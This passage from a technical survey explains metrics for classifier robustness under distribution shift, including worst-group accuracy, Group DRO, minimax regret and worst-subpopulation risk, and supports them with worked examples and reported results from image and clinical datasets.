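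The score can be lowered without retraining the whole model. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) only rescaled the class probabilities of a finished network. They had trained the network on a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in which the most common class had 100 times as many training examples as the rarest. With δ = 1, the worst-case accuracy over class proportions rose from 43.3% to 75.5%, and the average accuracy over the ten classes rose from 69.3% to 80.2%. However, the comparison started from equal class proportions, which already favours a correction for rare classes.

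### Choosing δ

The ranking can depend on the radius δ. Classifier 2 scores 0.10 + 0.15√δ and classifier 3 scores 0.15 for every δ, so classifier 2 is better below δ = 0.11 and worse above it. Doubling group B from 10% to 20% gives a Pearson divergence of 0.11. With two groups, then, a user who can say how far the proportions might plausibly move can calculate δ. With many groups, δ is harder to interpret because the same value allows a large change in one group or small changes in all of them.

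*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) avoids the choice by letting the groups occur in any proportions, so the score depends only on the worst group. That can be too severe when there are many groups. In an example from *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020), a standard network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is wrong about 24% of the time overall but about 80% on some classes. Few users expect a stream of photographs that all show the same hard object. If the classes are equally common, shifting to a single class takes a Kullback-Leibler divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained against class proportions within a limited Kullback-Leibler radius, as Hu and colleagues had done with class shifts, and scaled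 the method to ImageNet.

Wei and colleagues report the score at several radii instead of picking one. Their "δ-worst accuracy" is one minus the structural adversarial risk, except that the user may choose the distribution at the centre of the ball. They usually centre it on equal group proportions rather than the training proportions. The table shows some of their results on the CelebA set of celebrity portraits. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the four groups combine hair colour with gender. Blond men are rare in the training data, so a network can do well on average by associating blond hair with women.

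| Accuracy (%) | Training proportions | Equal groups (δ = 0) | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.3 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 66.0 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 81.5 | 79.7 |
| Rescaled ERM | 90.7 | 89.1 | 86.8 | 84.7 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| Group DRO | 92.6 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 88.2 |

Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples that a first network gets wrong, rescaled ERM is the method of Wei and colleagues, and Group DRO trains on the worst group's loss. ERM comes first under the training proportions and last everywhere else. It loses 14 points when the centre of the ball moves to equal groups, before any adversarial shift, so the centre deserves as much thought as the radius. δ matters less for the other methods. Group DRO leads them throughout, and rescaled ERM's four-point lead over Just Train Twice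 shrinks until, on the worst group, their difference is much smaller than the variation between runs.

### Choosing the groups

The user must also supply the groups. Hu and colleagues see this as the purpose of the metric, because users build their assumptions about the shift into the metric by choosing the groups. But a grouping that looks reasonable can hide the shift that matters.

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex than for the other. Attempts to fix this by rebalancing the data between men and women failed. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these were not equally common in men and women. Once the test data were balanced for drains and wires, the model did equally well for both sexes.

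They built four datasets on this pattern. In half of the data (sex 0), a misleading attribute agrees with the label in 95% of cases, and in the other half (sex 1) it agrees in 80%. In the test data it agrees half the time, so it is useless there. A classifier that relies completely on the attribute is wrong on 5% of sex 0 and 20% of sex 1, or 12.5% overall. If the user groups the data by sex, the classifier's structural risk at δ = 0.5 is 17.8%, and it cannot exceed 20% at any radius. If the user groups the data by whether the attribute agrees with the label, the classifier is never wrong in one group and always wrong in the other. Its structural risk at the same δ is then 35.9%, and when δ reaches about 1.3 it passes 50%, the classifier's expected error on the test data. The grouping matters far more than the radius here because changing the proportions of the sexes cannot produce the shift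 in the test data.

Alloula and colleagues measured how the choice of groups affects training, using four methods and up to 15 groupings for each. Some groupings gave large improvements over ERM, while others did worse. The researchers trace the difference to how close reweighting the groups can bring the training distribution to the test distribution, measured in Kullback-Leibler divergence. A gap in accuracy between two groups is therefore not enough reason to choose them. The same is true when the groups define a metric, but the error is harder to notice because a bad grouping makes a classifier look robust. Completely random groups would all have about the same error rate, so the structural score would be close to the ordinary error rate.

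### Shifts inside a group

Even with the right groups, the metric assumes that the data within each group do not change, so it would not account for a new scanner that makes every ill patient's film harder to read. Users can split the groups further, for example by scanner, but only along differences already in the data, and smaller groups make the estimate noisier.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) proposes a two-level uncertainty set. The groups can occur in any proportions, as in Group DRO, and the distribution inside each group g can also change, as long as no example has to move further than a radius ε_g. This is a strict form of the Wasserstein distance, which limits the longest move instead of the average one.

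In practice the method moves each example's internal representation, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. With two classes and a linear final layer, the worst move of length ε lowers the margin from m to m − ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the final layer's weight vector. Training averages the loss at this lower margin within each group and minimises the average for the worst group. The length ε is proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. Small groups therefore get more protection, which makes sense because their training examples are a less reliable guide to what the group looks like.

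To test the method, its developers changed the rarest group between training and testing on three datasets. On CelebA, they used blond men without glasses for training and blond men with glasses for testing. On CMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading clue, they rotated the digits of one group by 90 degrees. On Waterbirds, which shows land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, they changed the mix of species. They report that the method had the highest worst-group accuracy on all three shifted datasets and was among the best on the originals. Most competing methods lost a good deal of accuracy on Waterbirds after the shift.

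In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) repeated the comparison on CelebA and CMNIST and added CivilComments, a set of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or harmless. The figures are worst-group accuracies averaged over three runs.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA | CMNIST | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 59.2 | 71.3 | 34.8 |
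| Hierarchical sets | 72.4 | 72.7 | 40.8 |
| Learned settings, no movement within groups | 77.0 | 73.9 | 57.9 |
| Learned settings and a learned radius for each group | 82.8 | 74.2 | 57.4 |

Group DRO reached 88.2% on CelebA in Wei and colleagues' unshifted test, so the shift to blond men with glasses seems to lower its result by almost 30 points, though the two experiments differ in other ways. A score based on group proportions gives no indication of such a drop. The hierarchical sets recover 13 points of it, but the shifted test set contains only 116 blond men, so this gain amounts to about 15 photographs. On CMNIST the gain is little more than a point, and on CivilComments it is about as large as the variation between runs.

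The last two rows show results for Shen and colleagues' method, which learns the settings of robust training from held-out data and also trains the body of the network on those data. With the radius fixed at zero, so that representations do not move within a group, it beats the original hierarchical method on all three datasets. Learning a radius for each group adds almost six points on CelebA, which is within the spread of the runs, and almost nothing on the other two datasets. When most of the training data lacked group labels, the learned radii shrank to zero on CMNIST, and forcing them to stay positive made the results worse on all three datasets. The evidence that moving representations helps against shifts within a group therefore comes mainly from CelebA.

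Shen and colleagues also criticise the original tests. On CMNIST only the test digits were rotated, so the validation data used for tuning did not reflect the shift, and results varied by 8 to 10 points between random seeds. They rotated the validation digits too, which made the results more stable but lets developers tune for the shift in advance. They left out Waterbirds because it contains mislabelled examples and its smallest group has only 56 training images. They also judged that existing methods had reached a ceiling on it, even after a shift within the groups, which is hard to reconcile with the large drops reported in 2025.

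The hierarchical set would need some changes to serve as a metric, because its radius is a distance in each network's own internal representation, and networks can scale theirs differently. If one doubles every number in the representation and halves the final layer's weights, the network makes the same predictions, but a move of length ε now lowers the margin by half as much, so the network looks more robust. To compare classifiers fairly, one would have to measure the moves on the inputs themselves or in a representation that all the classifiers share.

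## From 2019: accuracy on the worst named group

If the groups may occur in any proportions, as Sagawa and colleagues allow, the structural adversarial risk equals the worst group's error rate, because a weighted average of the groups' error rates cannot exceed the largest of them. Worst-group accuracy, which is one minus this error rate, has become a common score for robustness to group shifts.

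### How large a shift the score covers

To move all the data into a group with share p, the adversary gives that group a weight of 1/p and every other group a weight of 0. The Pearson divergence of this shift is

p(1/p − 1)² + (1 − p)(0 − 1)² = 1/p − 1,

and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is log(1/p).

In the two-group example, group B has a 10% share, so shifting all the weight to it gives a Pearson divergence of 9. At this radius, the structural adversarial risk of classifier 2 is 0.10 + √9 × 0.15 = 0.55, which is its error rate in group B. The risk stays the same at any larger radius. Classifier 1 is wrong on 10% of each group, so its risk is 10% at every radius.

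For a group that makes up 1% of the data, the divergence is 99, so worst-group accuracy covers much larger shifts when the list includes a rare group. It also depends on only one group's accuracy. A classifier that is wrong on 55% of each group has the same worst-group accuracy as classifier 2, which is wrong on only 5% of group A, so it makes sense to report average accuracy as well.

### Group DRO

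Sagawa and colleagues used both scores in 2019 to study large neural networks. They built Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, and took the hair-colour task from CelebA. They also used MultiNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nothing", so a model can take a negation as a sign of contradiction. The smallest of the six groups contains sentences that follow and include a negation.

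| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4,795 | 162,770 | 206,175 |
| Training examples in the smallest group | 56 | 1,387 | 1,521 |
| ERM, average accuracy (%) | 97.3 | 94.8 | 82.5 |
| ERM, worst group (%) | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, worst group (%) | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM stopped early, worst group (%) | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO stopped early, worst group (%) | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

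Group DRO keeps a weight for each group during training. At each step it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss. With standard settings, this helped on Waterbirds but did almost nothing on the other two datasets. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including those in the smallest groups, and failed only on new examples from the small groups. Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, reweighting has almost no effect.

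Group DRO worked once regularisation stopped the networks from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues either ended training early or penalised large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times as heavily as usual. The networks then misclassified some examples, and under ERM those errors fall on the rare groups, because these groups add little to the average loss. With the heavy penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. On test images the figures were 21.3% and 84.6%. Regularisation without Group DRO made accuracy on the worst group much lower, although ERM's average accuracy was still 95.7%.

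Even with the penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues then added a term proportional to 1/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size, to give small groups more weight in training. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

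A simpler method is to draw examples from each group equally often. After wider tuning of all the methods, this sampling reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 83.3% on the worst CelebA group, not far behind Group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. On the worst MultiNLI group it reached 64.8%, slightly below ERM, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

### The curve from the average to the worst class

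Ordinary accuracy and worst-group accuracy are the two ends of a curve. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues plotted this curve for shifts in class proportions. They computed a trained model's error rate on each class and, for each Kullback-Leibler radius τ, found the class proportions within that radius that gave the highest overall error. At τ = 0, that error is the ordinary error rate, and with no limit on τ, it is the error rate on the worst class.

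The same calculation works for other groups. The following table compares classifier 2 with classifier 3, which is wrong on 15% of each group.

| Radius τ | Largest share of group B | Error of classifier 2 | Error of classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.044 | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 18% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 1 | 69% | 39% | 15% |
| 2.3 | 100% | 55% | 15% |

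Worst-group accuracy shows only the last row, where classifier 3 is far better. The curve also shows the crossover calculated earlier, at a 20% share of group B.

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that the worst distribution at τ = 1 was already concentrated on a few hard classes. Their robust training method lowered the worst-case error at large radii by about 8 points on the training images but only about 2.5 points on the validation images. It worked best with a training radius of 0.1, and larger radii made training unstable. The training radius is therefore a poor guide to how large a shift a model can withstand, which has to be read from the curve.

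### Hard groups and fragile classifiers

Training for the worst group has been less successful on hospital records. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions for about 264,000 patients in three databases. They grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. They compared ERM on all the data with separate models for each group, equal sampling of groups, choosing settings by performance on the worst group, and several forms of Group DRO. With few exceptions, the alternatives did no better than ERM, whether measured overall, in each group or in the worst group.

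The choice of groups may explain much of the difference from the 2019 results. Sagawa and colleagues defined their groups around a clue they knew was misleading. The clinical groups were demographic, and there was no known misleading clue that Group DRO could train the models to ignore.

The clinical study measured cross-entropy, AUC and calibration (how well the predicted probabilities match the outcomes), and which group was worst depended on the metric. It did not use accuracy, which is not very informative when outcomes are rare. Only about 2% of the patients in the largest database died in hospital, so predicting survival for everyone would be about 98% accurate.

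Cross-entropy depends heavily on how common the outcome is. In the largest database, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 45 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 90. A model that gives every patient the death rate of their age group has a cross-entropy of 0.037 in the younger group and 0.170 in the older one. The older group's loss is more than four times as high, even though the model doesn't distinguish between patients within either group. With few exceptions, groups with higher outcome rates did have higher losses, and this order was essentially unrelated to AUC or calibration.

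Accuracy has a similar problem, because some groups are harder to classify than others. Suppose two in five films from an old scanner are too blurred to show whether the patient is ill, and half of the patients in those blurred films are ill. Expected accuracy on that scanner's films can then be at most 80%. A worst-group accuracy of 79% would be close to the best possible there, whereas the same score on sharp films might mean that the classifier relies on a misleading clue. In both cases, the score correctly predicts accuracy if all future films come from that group, but it doesn't show whether a better classifier exists.

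Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, studied models that predict the true probability of the outcome given the available inputs. No model can predict better from the same inputs. Even so, these models were not guaranteed to perform equally across groups under any of the types of group difference the paper studied.

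They recommend comparing a group's error rate with that of the whole population, reweighted to have the same mix of cases as the group. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones in every group. If 10% of group A's cases are severe and 50% of group B's are, its error rate is 13% in group A and 25% in group B. When the evaluator reweights the whole population so that half its cases are severe, the error rate is also 25%, so the mix of cases explains the gap. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the classifier is any good, because the result would be the same even if a better classifier could cut the error rate on severe cases to 15%.

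### Regret relative to the best attainable error

Another remedy is to subtract the lowest attainable error in each group from the classifier's error in that group, then score the classifier by the largest difference, called its worst-case regret. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes this for training, but one can also use it to compare trained models.

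Suppose the lowest attainable error is 2% in group A and 30% in group B. One classifier has error rates of 20% and 31%, and another has 3% and 32%. Worst-group accuracy is one point higher for the first, although it makes ten times as many errors as necessary in group A. The first classifier's worst-case regret is 18 points, compared with 2 points for the second.

Comparing models by regret can also lead us to choose the wrong one. The following table adapts an example from Agarwal and Zhang in which only three models are available. The lowest error that any of them achieves is 0% in group 1 and 40% in group 2.

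| | Error in group 1 | Error in group 2 | Worst error | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model a | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60 points |
| Model b | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50 points |
| Model c | 51% | 40% | 51% | 51 points |

Regret selects model b, which is one point better than model c in group 1 but 50 points worse in group 2. Agarwal and Zhang think model c is arguably the right choice. The problem is that the standard for group 1 comes from model a, which is useless in group 2, and no single model can meet the standards for both groups.

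The lowest attainable error is also unknown in practice. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) describes a training method that estimates it by maintaining a separate model for each group. But in the clinical comparison, separate models generally did no better than the one trained on everyone, so their error can be a poor estimate of the lowest attainable. An evaluator could instead use the best known result for each group, but the regret would then change whenever someone published a better model.

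Training for regret can also be computationally hard. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that the problem is NP-hard with several data sources and general convex limits on how they may mix, so no efficient general algorithm is known. Scoring a finished model against a fixed list of groups is much easier because it takes only one subtraction per group.

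### Noise in small groups

Worst-group accuracy is often measured on very few test examples. Sagawa and colleagues' best worst-group accuracy for Group DRO on CelebA was 88.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which implies that the group had fewer than 200 test photographs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 84.4% to 93.4%. The standard deviation for average accuracy was only 0.2 points.

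Equal sampling scored 83.3% on the same group, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If we treat the two results as independent, the 95% interval for Group DRO's 5.6-point lead runs from −1.5 to 12.7, so the lead could be due to chance. Both methods classified the same photographs, so comparing them photograph by photograph could give a narrower interval. ERM's 47.8% is too far below both scores to be due to chance.

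Chance also biases this score downward, because the group with the lowest measured accuracy tends to be one that scored low by chance. If a classifier has a true accuracy of 90% in every group and each group has 180 test examples, its measured worst-group accuracy will average about 87.7% with four groups and about 85.8% with 20. A longer list of groups therefore makes a classifier look less robust even if it works equally well in all of them.

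Rare outcomes make this worse. In the clinical study, the AUC for predicting deaths among patients aged 18 to 30 was 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.80. That age group had 24,638 patients, but only about 40 of those in the test data can have died. Combining the study's six age bands, two sexes and five categories of race and ethnicity would give 60 groups, many with hardly any deaths. To compute intervals for the worst case, Pfohl and colleagues resampled the test data 1,000 times and identified the worst group again each time, so the intervals account for uncertainty about which group is worst.

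### Results for current models

Researchers still use worst-group accuracy to compare new training methods. For example, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, report that their method scores higher than earlier ones on several image and text tasks. It discourages a network from encoding the misleading clue in its internal representation.

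The largest recent comparison covers vision-language models, which can classify a photograph without further training by choosing the best-fitting written description. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 publicly available models on CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, a model must tell city cars from country cars, although the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may mislead it. The combinations of car type, background and object form eight groups.

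One model had the highest reported worst-group accuracy on both datasets, 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Its CelebA score is about the same as Group DRO's 88.9%, though the model had no training for this task and used no group labels. Both scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of 194 results on the test data. Nearly all the published UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests 125 test images per group. With that group size, the 95% interval for 86.4% would run from about 80% to 92%.

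Average accuracy was a poor guide to these scores. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars, differences too large to be noise. In 26 comparisons where only model size changed, the larger model did better on ImageNet in 25, but worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose about as often as it fell, with an average change of −4.2 points. Larger models tended to be more accurate when the background and the object both matched the car, but size made little difference when both were misleading.

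Sarridis and colleagues found a more consistent link with the amount of training data. They also credit careful data selection with a gain of up to 25 points, because models trained on the filtered DFNDR-2B dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. The evidence for this second claim is weaker because the two sets of models also differ in architecture, and because models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another curated dataset of about that size, averaged only 49.7%. The study covers no proprietary models and none with more than 3.6 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the strongest current systems would score.

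### The list of groups

All these scores depend on which groups the evaluator lists. Splitting a group can lower the true worst-group accuracy but never raise it, because a group's accuracy is a weighted average of its parts' accuracies. Scores based on different lists are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and data.

A list of groups can also miss the relevant shift, as in the earlier example of grouping by sex. This happened again when Alloula and colleagues trained networks to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with pacemakers as a misleading clue. On data like the training data, ERM's accuracy was 84.1% for the sex on which it did worse. If grouping by sex captured the relevant shift, accuracy should stay at or above that level for any mix of men and women. On the test data, where pacemakers no longer went with the disease, accuracy was 65.9%. Grouping by pacemaker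 would not have revealed the problem either, because the worse of those two groups scored 86.9%. The evaluator has to group by both pacemaker and diagnosis to isolate the patients for whom the clue is wrong.

The groups used for scoring need not be the best ones for training. Alloula and colleagues also scored models on the worse of two groups that differed in how reliable the clue had been. ERM reached 70.5%, training on those same two groups gave 69.4%, and training on groups defined by combinations of the clue and the label gave 77.9%.

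It is hard to list every misleading clue in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 distinct ones in questions about real-world images and found that even the best of the 15 large vision-language models it tested often relied on them. Worst-group accuracy can detect this reliance only if someone has already identified the clue and labelled the test examples for it.

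## From 2020: worst-case error over subpopulations nobody has named

An evaluator can specify subpopulations without listing them, by choosing the attributes that might define them, such as age, sex and hospital, and the smallest size that matters. Li and colleagues call these attributes the core attributes, Z. Their score is a classifier's average loss on the worst subpopulation that is definable by Z and makes up at least a fraction α of the data. Z can include continuous variables such as age in years, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose age bands.

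The idea comes from research on treatment effects. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, asked whether a treatment that works on average also works in every subpopulation above a given size. In one of their examples, the treatment is Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and the outcome is visits to the doctor. Among Hispanic US citizens in a 2009 survey, the sign of the effect depended on whether they had a professional degree. An analyst who looked at ethnicity and education separately could miss this.

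Classifiers can fail in the same way. Suppose young men, old men, young women and old women are equally numerous, and a classifier is wrong on 20% of young men and 20% of old women but never on the other two groups. Its error rate is 10% among men, women, the young and the old, so worst-group accuracy computed over sex and age separately doesn't show the disparity. If Z contains both sex and age, the score at α = 0.5 is 20%.

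### A tail average of conditional risks

The conditional risk R(Z) is the classifier's expected loss among examples with the same value of Z. As in structural adversarial risk, a shift changes only how common each value of Z is, so the density ratio is a function r(Z). The minimum size α caps this ratio at 1/α, as in ordinary CVaR. The score is then

worst-subpopulation loss = the largest average under p of r(Z) × R(Z),

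where r(Z) is never negative, averages 1 and never exceeds 1/α. This is the definition of CVaR with the conditional risk in place of the loss on each example. The adversary gives the maximum weight to the values of Z with the highest conditional risk, so the score is the average of R(Z) over the worst fraction α of the data. If Z is a category, the score is a structural adversarial risk with a cap on the weights.

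In the two-group example, let Z be the group and α = 0.2. The worst fifth of the data for classifier 2 consists of all of group B, which is 10% of the data, and an equal amount of group A. Half of this subpopulation has an error rate of 55% and half has 5%, so the score is 0.30. Classifier 1 is wrong on 10% of both groups and scores 0.10. If the adversary can select individual examples, both classifiers score 0.10/0.2 = 0.50.

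| Smallest subpopulation, α | Classifier 1, Z = group | Classifier 2, Z = group | Either classifier, single examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| 5% | 10% | 55% | 100% |

When α is no larger than group B's share, the score equals the worst group's error rate. At larger values of α, the score also depends on group A.

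Jeong and Namkoong recommend choosing α based on knowledge of the application, such as the size of a minority group that the study should cover. The guarantee then holds for every subpopulation of that size that Z can define, not only the one that prompted the choice. They suggest a smaller α when the sample is unrepresentative.

### How the choice of Z affects the score

The equivalence theorem does not generally apply to this score because the adversary can't separate errors from correct answers at the same value of Z. It does not apply to structural adversarial risk for the same reason. The theorem does apply if Z is the full input–label pair, or if Z is the full input and each input has only one possible label, because R(Z) is then 0 or 1 for every example.

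Almost every photograph in a test set is unique, and most have one clearly correct label, so an evaluator who puts the whole image into Z to avoid missing a subpopulation ends up ranking models by their error rate. The same can happen gradually as variables are added to Z. If age, hospital, scanner and diagnosis together nearly determine whether a classifier is right, most conditional risks are close to 0 or 1 and the score is close to min(1, e/α).

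Adding an attribute to Z can raise the worst-case error but never lower it, as with splitting a named group. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) proves the matching result for treatments, where averaging within covariates makes the effect on the worst-off look milder than it is. Kallus used a French experiment to study a hypothetical policy change that would move unemployed people from privately run to publicly run job counselling. The estimated average effect was a 1.22 percentage point rise in re-employment, with a 90% confidence interval that included zero. Using all the recorded covariates, Kallus found with 90% confidence that the average effect was negative in some subpopulation containing 56% of the people. Kallus detected no significant risk when using only age, dropping out of high school, African national origin and living in the Paris region.

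A short list of attributes can therefore make a classifier look robust, while a very long one turns the score back into the error rate. No choice of Z is right for every purpose, so the evaluator has to decide which attributes could plausibly change in frequency and should include those in Z.

### Estimating the score in two stages

If Z is a single categorical attribute with many examples of each value, the evaluator can measure R(Z) directly. With ten attributes, some of them continuous, hardly any two patients share the same value of Z, and the evaluator sees only one loss for each patient. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the score in two stages. They first fit a model that predicts the classifier's loss from Z on one part of the held-out data. They then apply this model to the other part and average its predictions over the fraction α of examples with the highest predicted loss.

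This "plug-in" estimate depends heavily on the first-stage model. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of every kind of patient, but the first-stage model's predictions vary at random because it has overfitted. If the highest fifth of those predictions averages 30%, the plug-in estimate is 30%, three times the true value. Predictions from flexible machine-learning models also approach the true values slowly as the data grow, and Kallus warns that confidence intervals based on the plug-in estimate may then be invalid.

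The remedy is to add a correction, the average difference between measured and predicted loss among the selected examples. Apart from ties at the threshold, this gives

average predicted loss + average (measured loss − predicted loss) = average measured loss,

with all the averages taken over the selected fraction α. The first-stage model now affects the result only through the examples it selects. In the overfitted case it selects a more or less random fifth of the patients, and the measured error rate there is about 10%, as it should be.

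Statisticians call such an estimate debiased because small errors in the first stage have almost no effect on it. These errors matter little because they swap a few examples just above the threshold for a few just below it, and the expected losses of these examples are nearly equal. Cross-fitting makes use of all the data by dividing it into several parts, fitting the first stage on all but one, measuring the loss on the remaining part, and repeating this for each part. Li and colleagues prove finite-sample guarantees for their procedure that depend on the number of attributes only through the first stage's prediction error.

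Large errors in the first stage still bias the corrected score, making a classifier look more robust than it is. For example, if the first-stage model cannot tell groups A and B apart, it selects a random fifth of the data, and classifier 2 appears to score 10% instead of 30%. The bias is in this direction because no selection of this size can have a higher expected loss than the true worst one. Kallus proves the corresponding property for treatments and presents it as an advantage, since an analyst who finds harm this way can trust the finding. It is a problem for someone who wants to certify that a classifier is safe, because the score can understate the worst-case loss.

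As with named groups, error is harder to measure on smaller subpopulations. With 1,000 held-out examples and a score of 30%, the standard error is about three points at α = 0.2 and more than six at α = 0.05. Jeong and Namkoong derive the sample sizes needed to detect a given effect, which also grow as α shrinks.

### The certificate α*

An evaluator may know what error rate is acceptable but not which subpopulation size α to use. Li and colleagues therefore report α*, the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case loss stays acceptable. A lower α* means a more robust classifier.

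For classifier 2, with Z as the group and α at least 0.1, the score is 0.05 + 0.05/α. If the highest acceptable error rate is 20%, α* is one third, so every subpopulation definable by Z that contains at least a third of the data has an acceptable error rate. Some smaller ones do not. If the limit is 15%, α* rises to one half.

Classifier 1 has an α* of zero in both cases, since neither of its groups exceeds the limit. So does classifier 3, which is wrong on 15% of each group. The certificate can therefore be the same for classifiers whose error rates differ by half, so it is best reported next to the error rate. Bias in the estimate also biases α*, which is too small if the first stage misses the difficult patients.

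### Warfarin doses and satellite images

In one experiment, Li and colleagues used data on 4,788 patients to test a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly from person to person. On the worst subpopulations, the model's loss was up to six times its average over all patients. This is a regression task, so the equivalence theorem does not apply to it.

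The second experiment used satellite images from the Functional Map of the World, where a model must recognise how people use a building or piece of land. Several models had similar accuracy, around 60%, but different worst-subpopulation scores. CLIP WiSE-FT was the best of them on later images. It averages the parameters of CLIP, a vision-language model, before and after further training on the task. It reached 56% accuracy overall but only 38% in Africa.

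These scores used cross-entropy, not the 0-1 loss, so the experiment does not test the version of the metric that counts errors. If two models make the same errors but one is more confident in them, their cross-entropy scores can differ, while their 0-1 scores are equal for every choice of Z. Some of the difference between models in the satellite experiment may therefore reflect their confidence instead of which examples they misclassified.

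The metric also does not guarantee good performance in later years. It assumes that images with the same core attributes keep the same expected loss, but the appearance of buildings within a region can change. The comparison is useful evidence that a score computed in advance can provide information that average accuracy does not, but it covers one dataset and few models.

CLIP WiSE-FT no longer leads this benchmark. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that WiSE-FT did well on unshifted images with a tuned mixing weight but had limited gains under shift. The paper's method had the highest worst-group accuracy on the shifted images, though a simpler baseline matched it.

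### Describing the worst subpopulation

A hospital can infer from a high score that some patients are poorly served, but not who they are. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, add a step that describes these patients. The team built a model to predict which hospital patients would deteriorate outside intensive care, and evaluated it on 60,998 stays at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network. Z contained 91 features, mostly the patients' other illnesses, along with age, sex and the circumstances of admission.

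The model's AUC was 0.986 for all patients and 0.919 for the worst 5%. The researchers set the lowest acceptable AUC at 0.944, the score of a second model that stood in for an existing product. The first model's AUC fell below this level when the worst subset was about 10% of the data or smaller.

They then trained a rule-based classifier to recognise that worst 10%, using combinations of up to three features. Thirteen subgroups remained after filtering for statistical significance and effect size. The model did worst on 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, where its AUC was 0.81. Nine of the 13 descriptions needed more than one feature, so checking one feature at a time would have missed them. When the researchers retrained the model with more patients from the worst subgroup, its AUC improved in that subgroup and overall.

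An exhaustive search over 34,716 subgroups defined by one or two features found 748 poor ones, including all 13. Many of the 748 overlapped heavily. On simulated data with one planted bad subgroup, the exhaustive search found it in 94.6% of trials and the new method in 83.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The exhaustive search became much slower as the number of features grew.

A different 5% of the patients could have an AUC below 0.919. The method selects the patients with the highest expected loss and then measures their AUC, but a high loss need not go with a low AUC, as the earlier clinical comparison by Pfohl and colleagues showed. Like any reweighting, the method also misses subgroups that are absent or nearly absent from the data, such as patients with HIV if the hospitals had treated almost none.

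### Letting only part of the distribution shift

The worst subpopulation may be one that no real change would produce. In the example with sex and age, it consists of young men and old women, and it is hard to think of a hospital that would treat only these two groups. An evaluator may also know that some aspects of the population will stay the same.

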